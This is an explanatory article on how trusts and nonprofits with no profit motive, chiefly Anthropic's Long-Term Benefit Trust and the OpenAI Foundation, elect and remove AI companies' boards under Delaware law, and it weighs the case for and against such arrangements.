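# How Trusts and Nonprofits Without a Profit Motive Elect and Remove the Boards of AI Companies

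## Who elects a company's board, and what a purpose body is

A purpose body is a trust, nonprofit or foundation that must serve a stated purpose rather than the financial interest of owners. Two of the leading AI developers have given such a body power over who sits on their boards. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and whose shares began trading publicly in November 2026. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC. In most companies, the board is elected by stockholders, who generally bought their stock to make money.

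### Directors, executives and stockholders

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets the default rules. About two thirds of the Fortune 500 are also Delaware corporations, according to Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. In a large company, it mostly directs. Its work includes deciding on long-term plans and hiring and firing senior executives, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*.

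Directors decide as a group. By default, a majority of them must attend a meeting, and a majority of those present carries a decision. When every member of a seven-seat board attends, four votes win, so four directors chosen by the same person or body can carry any vote on which they agree.

Executives, whom the law calls officers, run the company from day to day, on terms that the bylaws or the board set. An officer can also be a director. Dario Amodei, for example, is Anthropic's chief executive and sits on its board. Stockholders provide capital and share in the company's gains, but owning stock doesn't give them the right to instruct managers. They vote mainly to elect directors, and also on some major transactions.

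Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* provisions, stockholders elect directors every year, each share carries one vote, and the candidates with the most votes take the seats. Someone who owns 51 of a company's 100 shares can therefore fill every seat. Holders of a majority of the shares can also dismiss a director with or without cause, though they normally need cause if the board has staggered terms.

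This makes electing directors the main way to control a company. A person who controls most of the board seats cannot give the chief executive orders, but can install directors who will replace him. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* says that Anthropic's Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and acts only through its say in who sits on the board. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the Nasdaq stock exchange counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the Trust can elect most of its board, so Anthropic may skip some of the exchange's usual requirements, such as an independent nominating committee.

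### The charter and its classes of shares

One vote per share is the default, but a company can change this in its charter. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the public document that creates a company's share classes and their voting rights. The Delaware Code requires it to list each class, the number of shares in it and the powers they carry. Under the Code's *Stock and Dividends* provisions, a class may have full, limited or no voting rights, plus other special rights. The charter may also let the holders of one class elect one or more directors in a class vote, which excludes other stockholders however much stock they own.

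Suppose a company has a million ordinary shares and one special share, and its charter lets the holder of the special share elect four of the seven directors. An investor who buys all the ordinary shares can elect only the other three. The special share need not pay a dividend, and trustees may hold and vote it. These rules don't require the holder to have money at stake in the company, and the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI depend on that.

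### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors and trustees owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the people, organization or purpose they serve. Directors of a Delaware corporation owe it to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of loyalty forbids them to use their position for their own gain, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Courts enforce these duties lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that a board made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest among most of its members, even if the decision turns out badly.

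In a conventional corporation, directors may look after customers, workers or the public only so far as this also serves the stockholders' financial interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Delaware created an alternative in 2013, the public benefit corporation (PBC), and both Anthropic and OpenAI Group have taken that form. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, the board of a PBC must balance three things:

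- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the specific public benefit that the charter names.

Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

The statute sets no weights or order of priority for the interests directors must consider. *Our structure* describes OpenAI's PBC as "required to advance its stated mission". That is stronger than the statute alone, which requires directors to weigh the mission but lets them conclude that money matters more. A PBC is also still a business. It can pay profits to its owners, which a nonprofit cannot do, as the law professor Jens Dammann explained to Engadget.

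The balancing duty is hard to enforce. A director meets it by making an informed, disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve that decision. The people the public benefit is meant to help have no claim against a director who neglects it, and only stockholders who hold a minimum stake can sue over how directors strike the balance.

In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, issued its first written decision on how this works when control of a PBC changes hands. MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their education, was short of cash. Two of its lenders, who already owned about a quarter of the stock, offered a rescue that would let them name a majority of the directors and convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round. The conversion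 would raise their stake to about 85%. Other stockholders sued the committee of directors that approved the deal, arguing that it had not searched hard enough for a better one.

A conventional board that sells control must try to get the best price reasonably available, under a rule named after a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon. The court in the stockholders' suit held that this rule does not fit directors who must balance three interests. It dismissed the suit because the stockholders had challenged only the search for better financing and had never alleged that the committee was uninformed about the other two interests.

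That ruling lets PBC directors accept less money for the sake of a public benefit but does not push them to. A board that considered all three interests and chose the money could claim the same protection. Cooley's lawyers observe that MPower's directors won because nobody had alleged a failure to balance; the directors never had to show that they had balanced anything. If courts defer this much, the outcome depends heavily on what the directors themselves care about, and so on who picks them. Anthropic had made a similar argument three years earlier in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company wrote that PBC status allows directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public, since the rights to elect, remove and sue directors all belong to stockholders. To address this, Anthropic created an unusual stockholder.

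### What counts as a purpose body

A purpose body is defined by its legal duty to use its power for a purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has this duty because it is a purpose trust, a trust set up to carry out a purpose, with no named people as beneficiaries. Its trustees are the people who control what it holds, here the stock that elects directors, and they must use it for the trust's purpose. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were outside counsel to Anthropic on the design, contrast this kind of trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* with the usual kind, which trustees manage for particular beneficiaries.

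The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, so it has no owners to pay profits to, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI states that the Foundation appoints all directors of the commercial company and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* adds that only the Foundation can appoint directors, but its right to remove them is not exclusive.

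A family trust is one of several arrangements that look like a purpose body from outside. It can hold enough voting stock to choose a company's whole board, but its trustees serve named relatives, and the trust usually exists to benefit them financially.

A founder with extra votes can be just as hard to outvote. Anthropic has founders with extra votes as well as a Trust. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, provides for a single Class F share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* compares this with SpaceX, where Elon Musk alone holds the power. Founders may believe in a company's purpose as firmly as any trustee, but they are also owners, and owners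 are ordinarily free to vote for their own benefit.

Advisory ethics boards have a purpose but no power to make decisions. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or his delegate makes the decision. Such a group can be overruled even when it is right. A golden share is a special share that gives a government real power, but usually only to veto certain events, typically a sale of the company to foreigners or a breakup. The government holds it for reasons of national policy, which can change at the next election, and a veto stops a decision without changing who makes the next one.

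### Three meanings of "non-financial"

A purpose body can be "non-financial" in three senses. The shares it uses to elect directors may pay nothing. The body may own no other stake in the company, so it doesn't get richer when the company does. Or the people who run the body may have no money of their own at stake, which is what Anthropic means when it calls its trustees "financially disinterested".

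Anthropic's Class F share has no economic rights, but the seven founders who direct its vote have a financial stake in the company. Each held more than 240 million ordinary Class A shares in September 2026, counting certain stock options, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. An outsider can therefore infer very little about the voters' motives from the Class F share's lack of economic rights.

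| Test | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the shares that elect directors pay nothing? | Yes. Class T stock has no economic rights, according to Anthropic's prospectus. | Unclear. OpenAI mentions "special voting and governance rights" and does not state whether the stock behind them (OpenAI's Class N) pays anything. |
| Does the body own no other stake in the company? | Apparently yes. Its one reported holding is a single Class T share. | No. It held 26% of OpenAI Group in October 2025, plus a warrant for more. |
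| Do the people who run it have no money at stake? | Yes, by Anthropic's account. | Open. OpenAI does not state whether the Foundation's directors own stock in the company. |

The Trust's answers look cleaner, but some of them depend on Anthropic's own statements. Its prospectus describes a body "intended to operate" with disinterested trustees, which is only an aim. The agreement governing the Trust is not public, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, so outsiders cannot check what it forbids trustees to own. The terms have also changed. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, Morley and colleagues described Class T stock as having limited economic rights and a very small financial claim. According to the October 2026 prospectus, it has no economic rights.

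The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The warrant, a right to receive more shares later, yields significant additional stock if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. None of this is private wealth, because a nonprofit cannot hand its gains to the people who run it, but the Foundation still has a financial interest. If its appointees held back a profitable model, the Foundation could have less to spend on its charitable work.

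OpenAI says the link aligns incentives "around impact and growth". Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, sees a risk in it. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and she told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI lists all the original Foundation directors as independent except Sam Altman, its chief executive, but that listing does not establish whether the independent directors own stock.

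### Is choosing directors enough?

Even a purpose body that passed all of these tests would act on the company only indirectly. It elects directors, the directors vote, and executives carry out the board's decisions or supply the choices and information behind them. The directors it elects owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, like any other directors, and are not the body's agents. In a PBC, they must also balance the purpose against stockholders' financial interests.

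It is uncertain which decisions reach them. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for deferring to Anthropic's board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model. He called the selection of the five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

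OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023, when it removed Altman. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. A charter alone therefore cannot show whether choosing the directors is enough to hold a company to its purpose when the purpose costs money, so the answer has to come from evidence.

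## The case for giving board elections to people with no financial stake

Anthropic and its lawyers published their case for the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, when the Trust could elect only one director in five. They offered it as a hypothesis. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said that it was not yet ready to hold it up as a model for other companies. The reasoning, in that announcement and in the account by Morley and colleagues, depends on five claims:

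1. Advanced AI imposes large costs and benefits on people who have no dealings with the company that builds it.
2. Directors respond to whoever elects and removes them, so letting them consider the public changes little while investors hold the votes.
3. Electors with no money at stake will give outsiders more weight.
4. Those electors will be informed, competent and independent enough to act.
5. Investors will still supply capital.

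### Costs that fall on outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit of a deal that falls on someone who never agreed to it. Anthropic's examples include factory pollution and the risk that banks create for the financial system. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it might do them, but the general public has no contract with the company and so no way to bargain for compensation. Anthropic expected AI to produce externalities of unprecedented size, from national security risks to economic disruption, and argued that ordinary corporate governance serves the public worse as externalities grow.

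A hypothetical company worth $100 billion has a new model that would earn it $2 billion if released, but that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. If the harm occurs, the company can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth.

| | Company | Society as a whole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from the release | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Loss if the harm occurs | $100 billion | $500 billion |
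| Expected loss, at a 1% risk | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected result | plus $1 billion | minus $3 billion |

The company gains on average if the risk is below 2%, but society gains only if the risk is below 0.4%. If the possible harm were $5 trillion, the release would be far worse for society, but the company's figures would not change.

Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, caps the company's loss. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that this privilege makes sense only if someone insures against, regulates or compensates for the harm companies do. Nobody can compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe.

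Existing law makes companies bear some of these costs. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, writes in *Slippery slop* that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to AI developers. In the example, though, a court could award $500 billion against a company that can pay only $100 billion. Khan adds that executives can be personally liable, and that criminal law covers the worst conduct. That might deter executives more than a judgment against the company would, but it applies only if they have broken a law.

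Anthropic says that profit and safety usually support each other, because revenue pays for research on advanced models, and that it expects the Trust to stay out of ordinary commercial decisions. The Trust is there for extreme events. It could, for instance, favor leaders who examine a model for catastrophic risks over leaders who prioritize being first to market. This limited role makes the claim about externalities easier to defend but the Trust harder to judge, since years of good conduct in ordinary business reveal little about what would happen in a rare emergency.

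### Why permission may not be enough

The directors of a PBC could lawfully reject the release in the example, but investors who wanted the $2 billion could vote them out. The public would have no such power over directors who approved it, and those directors might share in the gain, because companies often pay directors partly in stock.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, describes a similar problem in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. He says Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run it. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused, but stockholders who wanted Musk's money could still have elected new directors to accept his offer.

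Giving the votes to a trust is also meant to make a company's promises more credible. A company can easily promise restraint while restraint barely reduces its profits, but it has good reason to break the promise once keeping it would reduce them substantially. Petrucci, in *Corporate Goodwill*, observes that even the strongest corporate supporters of employees and communities abandon their commitments in times of change, such as mergers and shifts in political power. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words had no legal force. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders wanted a legal structure that could commit the company to safety while still earning profits for investors. Founders and investors who give up votes early make it harder for themselves to back out later.

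The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explain why companies back out with a theory they call "amoral drift". Suppose a company avoids polluting, and a bidder who plans to raise its profits by polluting offers a high price for it. Small shareholders know that their few shares won't decide the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution feel little responsibility and sell. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and start polluting before a bidder can take over. Many directors also believe, often wrongly, that the law obliges them to maximize profit. Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder who wants to prevent this could write limits into the charter, create shares with unequal votes or set up a board like a charitable foundation's. Anthropic's Trust closely resembles these remedies.

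*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that such remedies protect AI companies from the wrong people, and that the real danger is "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own valuable equity and are indispensable to the company. Young companies have little cash, so they pay scarce engineers partly in shares, and a technology giant that supplies computing power may take a stake too. A sale of OpenAI employees' shares in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's employees and Microsoft helped force Sam Altman's return in 2023 without needing a vote.

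This is a serious objection, because a trust can replace every director it elects and still leave the company just as dependent on its engineers and its supply of chips. The article considers paying employees in shares whose number depends on the company's safety record, as judged by an outside body like the Trust. It notes that safety is hard to measure, and that employees usually receive such shares after three years, whereas some harms might take decades to appear. Another proposal is a bond that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. This would let it pay employees in cash, but few investors would want to buy such a bond.

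Part of the argument was that traditional shareholders posed virtually no threat, because Anthropic and OpenAI were private companies with few outside owners. But Anthropic is now a listed company, with the scattered shareholders and the stock price that worried Hart and Zingales. The Trust's votes help against a takeover bid, but not against a revolt by employees.

### Electors with nothing to gain

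Stockholders in the hypothetical company would share an expected gain of $1 billion from releasing the model. A trustee would gain nothing whether the company released it or not, and would have a duty to make the company balance profit against the interests of everyone it affects. So a trustee would have no financial reason to prefer directors who ignore outsiders.

But trustees with no financial stake also have no financial reason to work hard for the public. A trustee who spends weeks studying the company's safety practices gains nothing over one who skims a summary, and removing a director means a fight with people the trustee deals with regularly. According to Fried and Reiter (2026) in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the standard critique of "self-appointed mission guardians" is that these weak incentives will lead them to do too little under steady pressure from founders,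 investors and employees who own stock. The Harvard Law Review article adds that research on foundation-owned companies links success to foundation directors who feel like owners, a feeling that Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to develop in one-year terms.

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, agree with this critique but argue that guardians can also do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not continue its Israeli partner's license. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the partner what it needed to keep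 selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal, after which several safety-minded researchers left to start rival companies.

They count only three companies that have ever had such guardians, so the evidence is thin. The guardians may instead have failed because they had too little power to see their decisions through. Unilever found a way around the Ben & Jerry's directors, and OpenAI's board gave in within days. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who talked with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap in 2023 that stability was a key aim, though she could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*).

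Someone needs to be able to correct trustees who do too little or too much, and it is unclear who would do so for the public. Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors, and loops points out that the Trust doesn't have to file anything publicly. Morley and colleagues compare the arrangement to the board of a nonprofit hospital and list several checks on it. Trustees' terms end every year, and their fellow trustees decide whether to reelect them. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees. The company can sue to enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

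The public controls none of these checks. According to the Harvard Law Review article, stockholders might sue trustees who damage the company, but they would be very unlikely to sue trustees who let it pursue a dangerous but profitable strategy. In the invented example, stockholders would have good reason not to object to the release.

A defender of the Trust can reply that some lack of accountability is intentional, since electors who had to please investors would soon vote as investors do. That is a good reason to free trustees from investors, but it doesn't explain why investors and the company should be the only outsiders able to sue them. Fried and Reiter approve of the stockholders' power to end the Trust, which they call a "kill switch", because it deters trustees from doing too much, but the same threat could just as easily persuade trustees to do too little.

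### Information, competence and the choice of trustees

Trustees can only act on what they know. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees' agreement with Anthropic lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. The charter also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain major actions by the board.

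Much of what trustees learn still comes from managers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the Anthropic policy then in force, under which the Trust received the company's reports on what its models could do and how it protected them. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would share any decision to deploy a model with the board and the Trust before going ahead.

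This matters because the numbers in a release decision are estimates. Suppose managers in the invented company put the risk at 0.1% when it is really 1%. The expected harm would appear to be $0.5 billion, and releasing would seem to leave society $1.5 billion better off than not releasing. Trustees who cared only about the public would approve of it. They could ask for more information, but they would first have to suspect that something was missing.

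The best reply is that trustees only need to find directors who will judge individual models, and directors see far more of the company than trustees do. But directors depend on managers too. Former OpenAI directors have testified that Altman misled them, Fortune (2026) reported.

Anthropic has tried to answer doubts about competence with eminent trustees. The first five included the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety. Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July 2026. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) noted that critics still questioned the structure. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). People with established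 careers elsewhere have less to lose by annoying Anthropic, but a long career in central banking or astrophysics doesn't prepare them to judge whether a company's risk report left something out.

The trustees' independence is a separate worry, because Anthropic's own board picked the first ones, after a year-long search. Founders tend to choose people they find sensible, and those people can choose similar successors. The company responds that somebody had to pick the first group and that trustees have chosen new members since. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains. When Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson stepped down in 2026, both praised the commitment of Anthropic's leaders to safety and public benefit in the company's announcement. They may have seen a company keeping its word, or they may have grown close to the people they were supposed to watch, but a farewell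 message in a company announcement is weak evidence for either.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests a different way to choose trustees. A purpose trust would hold a share that can outvote all others, and a representative sample of the public would run the trust. These trustees could be drawn by lot or elected by people with an interest in the company. This would remove the founders' influence and give the public a real say. It would also make the trustees more dependent on the company for information, since most would start out knowing little about AI.

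### Whether investors will pay for restraint

According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believed the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. A trust that frightened investors away would therefore defeat its own purpose.

Giving board elections to people with no financial stake has not deterred investors in Anthropic so far. Fiegerman (2026) reported in June, in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*, that the company had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. In October, a Reuters report on KSL.com gave an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit purpose, according to NDTV Profit, and that some decisions might conflict even with long-term financial interests, according to The Straits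 Times.

It is harder to say why investors bought shares. They may accept the cost of the mission, or they may expect the Trust never to cost them much. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's designers may have included the kill switch because guardians pose a danger to investors. If investors are relying on the switch, their confidence suggests that the Trust may not be able to resist them. The kill switch can't fully explain why they bought, though, because OpenAI has also raised billions of dollars, and by Fried and Reiter's account its investors have no kill switch.

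The money also brings obligations that make restraint more expensive. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it, according to Common Dreams. That 80% averages roughly $41 billion a year, which Anthropic owes whether or not it releases its next model. In the first nine months of 2026 it had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion, according to figures in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute. Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and concludes that, despite their different structures, all three resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest. If that is right, a purpose body's success in attracting capital makes the rest of its job harder.

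### Regulation as an alternative

Many critics accept that AI creates enormous externalities and conclude that governments should deal with them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School made this argument in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), which drew five lessons and "one dire warning" from the turmoil at OpenAI. If AI became uncontrollable, he wrote, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down. In a passage that Board Agenda quotes, he wrote that even the most creative corporate designs "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". He returned to the subject in November 2026 in a podcast with Kevin Frazier, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), where they discussed what would make a company's safety commitments last when they are in stark tension with profit.

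A trust also governs only one company. If the invented company held back its model, a competitor could release a similar one, and society would bear the same risk. The Harvard Law Review article makes this point about employees and investors, who can go to companies with fewer scruples if they doubt the dangers of AI. A law can bind all the companies within a country's reach. But Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that competition from Chinese models might lead American developers to rethink their guardrails. Neither a trust nor an American statute would remove that pressure.

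Anthropic argued in 2023 that the technology was moving faster than the laws and norms that restrain other risky industries. Hart and Zingales argue more generally that governments can never write rules for every externality. In June 2026, Dario Amodei argued for both legislation, which he considers essential but slow, and self-governance, which is weaker but quicker. Yoshino and Lemos agree with him in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026). Both sit on that board, which Meta launched in 2019 to provide independent oversight of its platforms. They call Anthropic's Trust "genuinely innovative", and they also want overseers to come from many regions and cultures, apply standards the company can't change for convenience, and publish their decisions.

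Events in 2026 gave both sides evidence. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren’t Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its Mythos model could discover unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company judged the model too dangerous for public release and shared it with partners it chose. That looks like the restraint the Trust is supposed to encourage, but the article criticizes Anthropic for making the decision without involving a regulator or independent body.

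The US government also showed in June that it could move quickly. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart consider such improvised measures a poor replacement for an expert agency that could require safety testing. Common Dreams goes further, calling on Congress to set up licensing, with the power to stop a deployment, before AI companies sell any shares to the public.

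A trust and a licensing agency could coexist, but having a trust might make the agency less likely. Khan thinks self-regulation has this effect. She writes that Meta's efforts to oversee itself seemed designed mainly to keep the government away, and juries later heard evidence that the company had concealed serious harm to children and teenagers. If she is right, a trust that slightly improved one company's decisions could still leave the public worse off by delaying rules for all AI companies. There is little sign so far that Anthropic's Trust has caused such a delay. Three years after the company announced it, Ramzanali and Lenhart were describing a "growing chorus" in favor of reining in the industry, including some AI chief executives.

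## How a special class of shares elects and removes directors

Delaware law lets a company easily give a trust or nonprofit power over its board. The company's charter creates a class of shares with the right to elect certain directors, and the company issues those shares to the trust or nonprofit. Most of the rules that then apply are defaults that the charter can change, so two companies can use the same arrangement and get very different results.

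### Creating the class

An ordinary share carries a vote, a claim on dividends and a claim on whatever remains if the company closes. The Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* allows a charter to separate these rights. Holders of a special class get the dividends and payments on closure that the charter states, so if it states none, their shares carry votes but no economic rights.

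The charter can also make a class's powers depend on outside events, as long as it clearly states how those events change the powers. A class might start with the right to elect one director and gain the right to elect more as time passes or the company raises more money. Morley and colleagues described Anthropic's Class T stock this way in 2023. The body that receives the shares need not pay much for them. Directors may accept cash, property or any benefit to the corporation in return for stock, and their judgment of the payment's value is final unless there is actual fraud.

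### Electing directors to named seats

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a charter that lets a class of shares elect its own directors may also set how long they serve and how many votes each casts at board meetings. A minority of directors can therefore hold most of the votes. For example, three directors with two votes each could outvote four directors with one vote each, six to four.

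A class that elects four of seven directors can also lose its majority if the board grows. The bylaws set the number of directors unless the charter does. If the bylaws let the board add two seats and the ordinary stockholders fill both, the class elects only four of nine directors. A charter can prevent this by fixing the size of the board or by giving the class a majority of the seats however many there are. Anthropic appears to have done the second, since its prospectus describes the Class T directors as a majority of the board's authorized members.

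The Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it govern the vote. By default, holders of a majority of the class's shares must take part, and the candidates with the most votes win. If the class consists of one share, its holder alone makes up the required majority and decides who wins.

### Removing them

Stockholders can normally remove a director without cause, but if a particular class of shares elected the director, only holders of that class can vote on removal without cause. The holder of the special class can therefore remove the four directors that class elected for any reason or none. Investors don't have that power even if they own every ordinary share, so they can't remove those directors for making unprofitable decisions.

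The Delaware Code does not reserve removal *for* cause to the class in the same way. Unless the charter does, other stockholders may be able to remove a class director for cause, such as serious misconduct. This would be difficult. The newsletter Deal Lawyers (2020) notes that Delaware courts have set the threshold for cause so high that a would-be acquirer can't realistically use it to take over a board. The Court of Chancery can also remove a director, at the request of the corporation or of a stockholder suing on its behalf. A court must already have convicted the director of a felony, or ruled that they were disloyal, in connection with their duties. The Court of Chancery must also find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm.

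A company cannot protect its directors just by requiring cause for removal in its charter. The oil company VAALCO tried this, and when stockholders moved to replace its directors, the board announced that any removal would be void. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For-Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified Boards* (2016), the court struck the provision down in December 2015. It recognized only two exceptions to removal without cause: cumulative voting, which lets stockholders concentrate their votes on one candidate, and a staggered board, whose directors serve terms that end in different years.

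The exception for staggered boards could matter at Anthropic. According to the Reuters report on KSL.com, the company plans to divide its board into three groups with three-year terms once the founders' Class F stock is gone. A charter can opt out of the exception, but if Anthropic's charter keeps it for the Class T directors, the Trust might have to wait almost three years to replace someone it had just elected.

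### Filling empty seats and acting without a meeting

By default, the remaining directors whom the class elected can fill a seat left vacant by a removal, even if only one of them is left. If the class holder removes three of its four directors and names no successors, the fourth could choose all three replacements, perhaps people who share the views that led the holder to remove the others. If the holder removes all four, no remaining director can fill the seats under the default rule, so the holder must elect replacements.

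The charter or bylaws can change these rules. A bylaw that let the whole board fill any vacancy would be dangerous for a purpose body, because after it removed directors, the three directors it did not elect could choose the replacements. The purpose body can avoid a vacancy by removing the old directors and electing the new ones in the same document.

Unless the charter forbids it, stockholders can take any action by written consent, without a meeting, prior notice or a formal vote. Holders with enough votes to approve the action must sign the consent and deliver it to the company. If a class has only one share, its holder's consent is enough. A consent can take effect at once or up to 60 days later, and the chief executive may not learn about it until it arrives.

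Without this right, a class holder depends on meetings. The company must give stockholders 10 to 60 days' notice of a meeting, and only the board or people named in the charter or bylaws can call a special meeting. A hostile board could refuse to call one and make the holder wait for the annual meeting. If the board failed to hold that too, any stockholder could ask the Court of Chancery to order it, but only once 30 days had passed since the scheduled date or, if no date was scheduled, 13 months since the last annual election.

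### Weaker ways to control a board

When OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the company, it did not explain how. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, described three options in Engadget's *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. The nonprofit could own most of the ordinary shares, which would give it control "at least for a while". It could also own shares with extra votes or, "even better", a class of shares with the right to elect a majority of the board.

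These options differ most when the company raises money by selling new shares. Suppose a company has seven directors and 100 ordinary shares, and a purpose body owns 51 of the shares, enough to fill every seat. The company then sells 900 new shares to investors. The body still has its 51 shares, but they are now only 5.1% of the 1,000 shares, so it has almost no say in who the directors are.

Shares with extra votes lose power more slowly as the company sells new shares. If each of the body's 51 shares carries ten votes, it starts with 510 votes against 49. It loses its majority once the company has sold 461 new one-vote shares, which leaves each side with 510 votes. After 900 new shares, the body has about 35% of the votes.

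| What the purpose body has | With 100 shares | After 900 new shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51 ordinary shares | 51% of the votes; it can fill all seven seats | 5.1%; other stockholders can outvote it for every seat |
| 51 shares with ten votes each | 91% of the votes; it can fill all seven seats | 35%; other stockholders can outvote it if they unite |
| A contract to nominate four directors | It proposes four candidates; stockholders vote on them | It proposes four candidates; a larger group of stockholders votes on them |
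| One class share that elects four directors | It elects four of seven | It elects four of seven |

A company can fix this weakness in high-vote shares by making the number of votes adjust automatically. Anthropic's Class F share works this way and always carries 50.1% of the total votes on general matters. The votes of the Trust and of the founders' company do not depend on their economic stakes and will not be diluted, according to the prospectus as described in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report.

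High-vote shares can also apply to more decisions than a class share that only elects directors. They normally carry votes on every matter that goes to stockholders, such as a merger, whereas Anthropic's Class T stock carries no vote on general stockholder matters. The Trust can choose most of the directors who would negotiate a merger, but it can't vote on the merger itself. An amendment to the company's charter could also weaken or remove a class share's rights.

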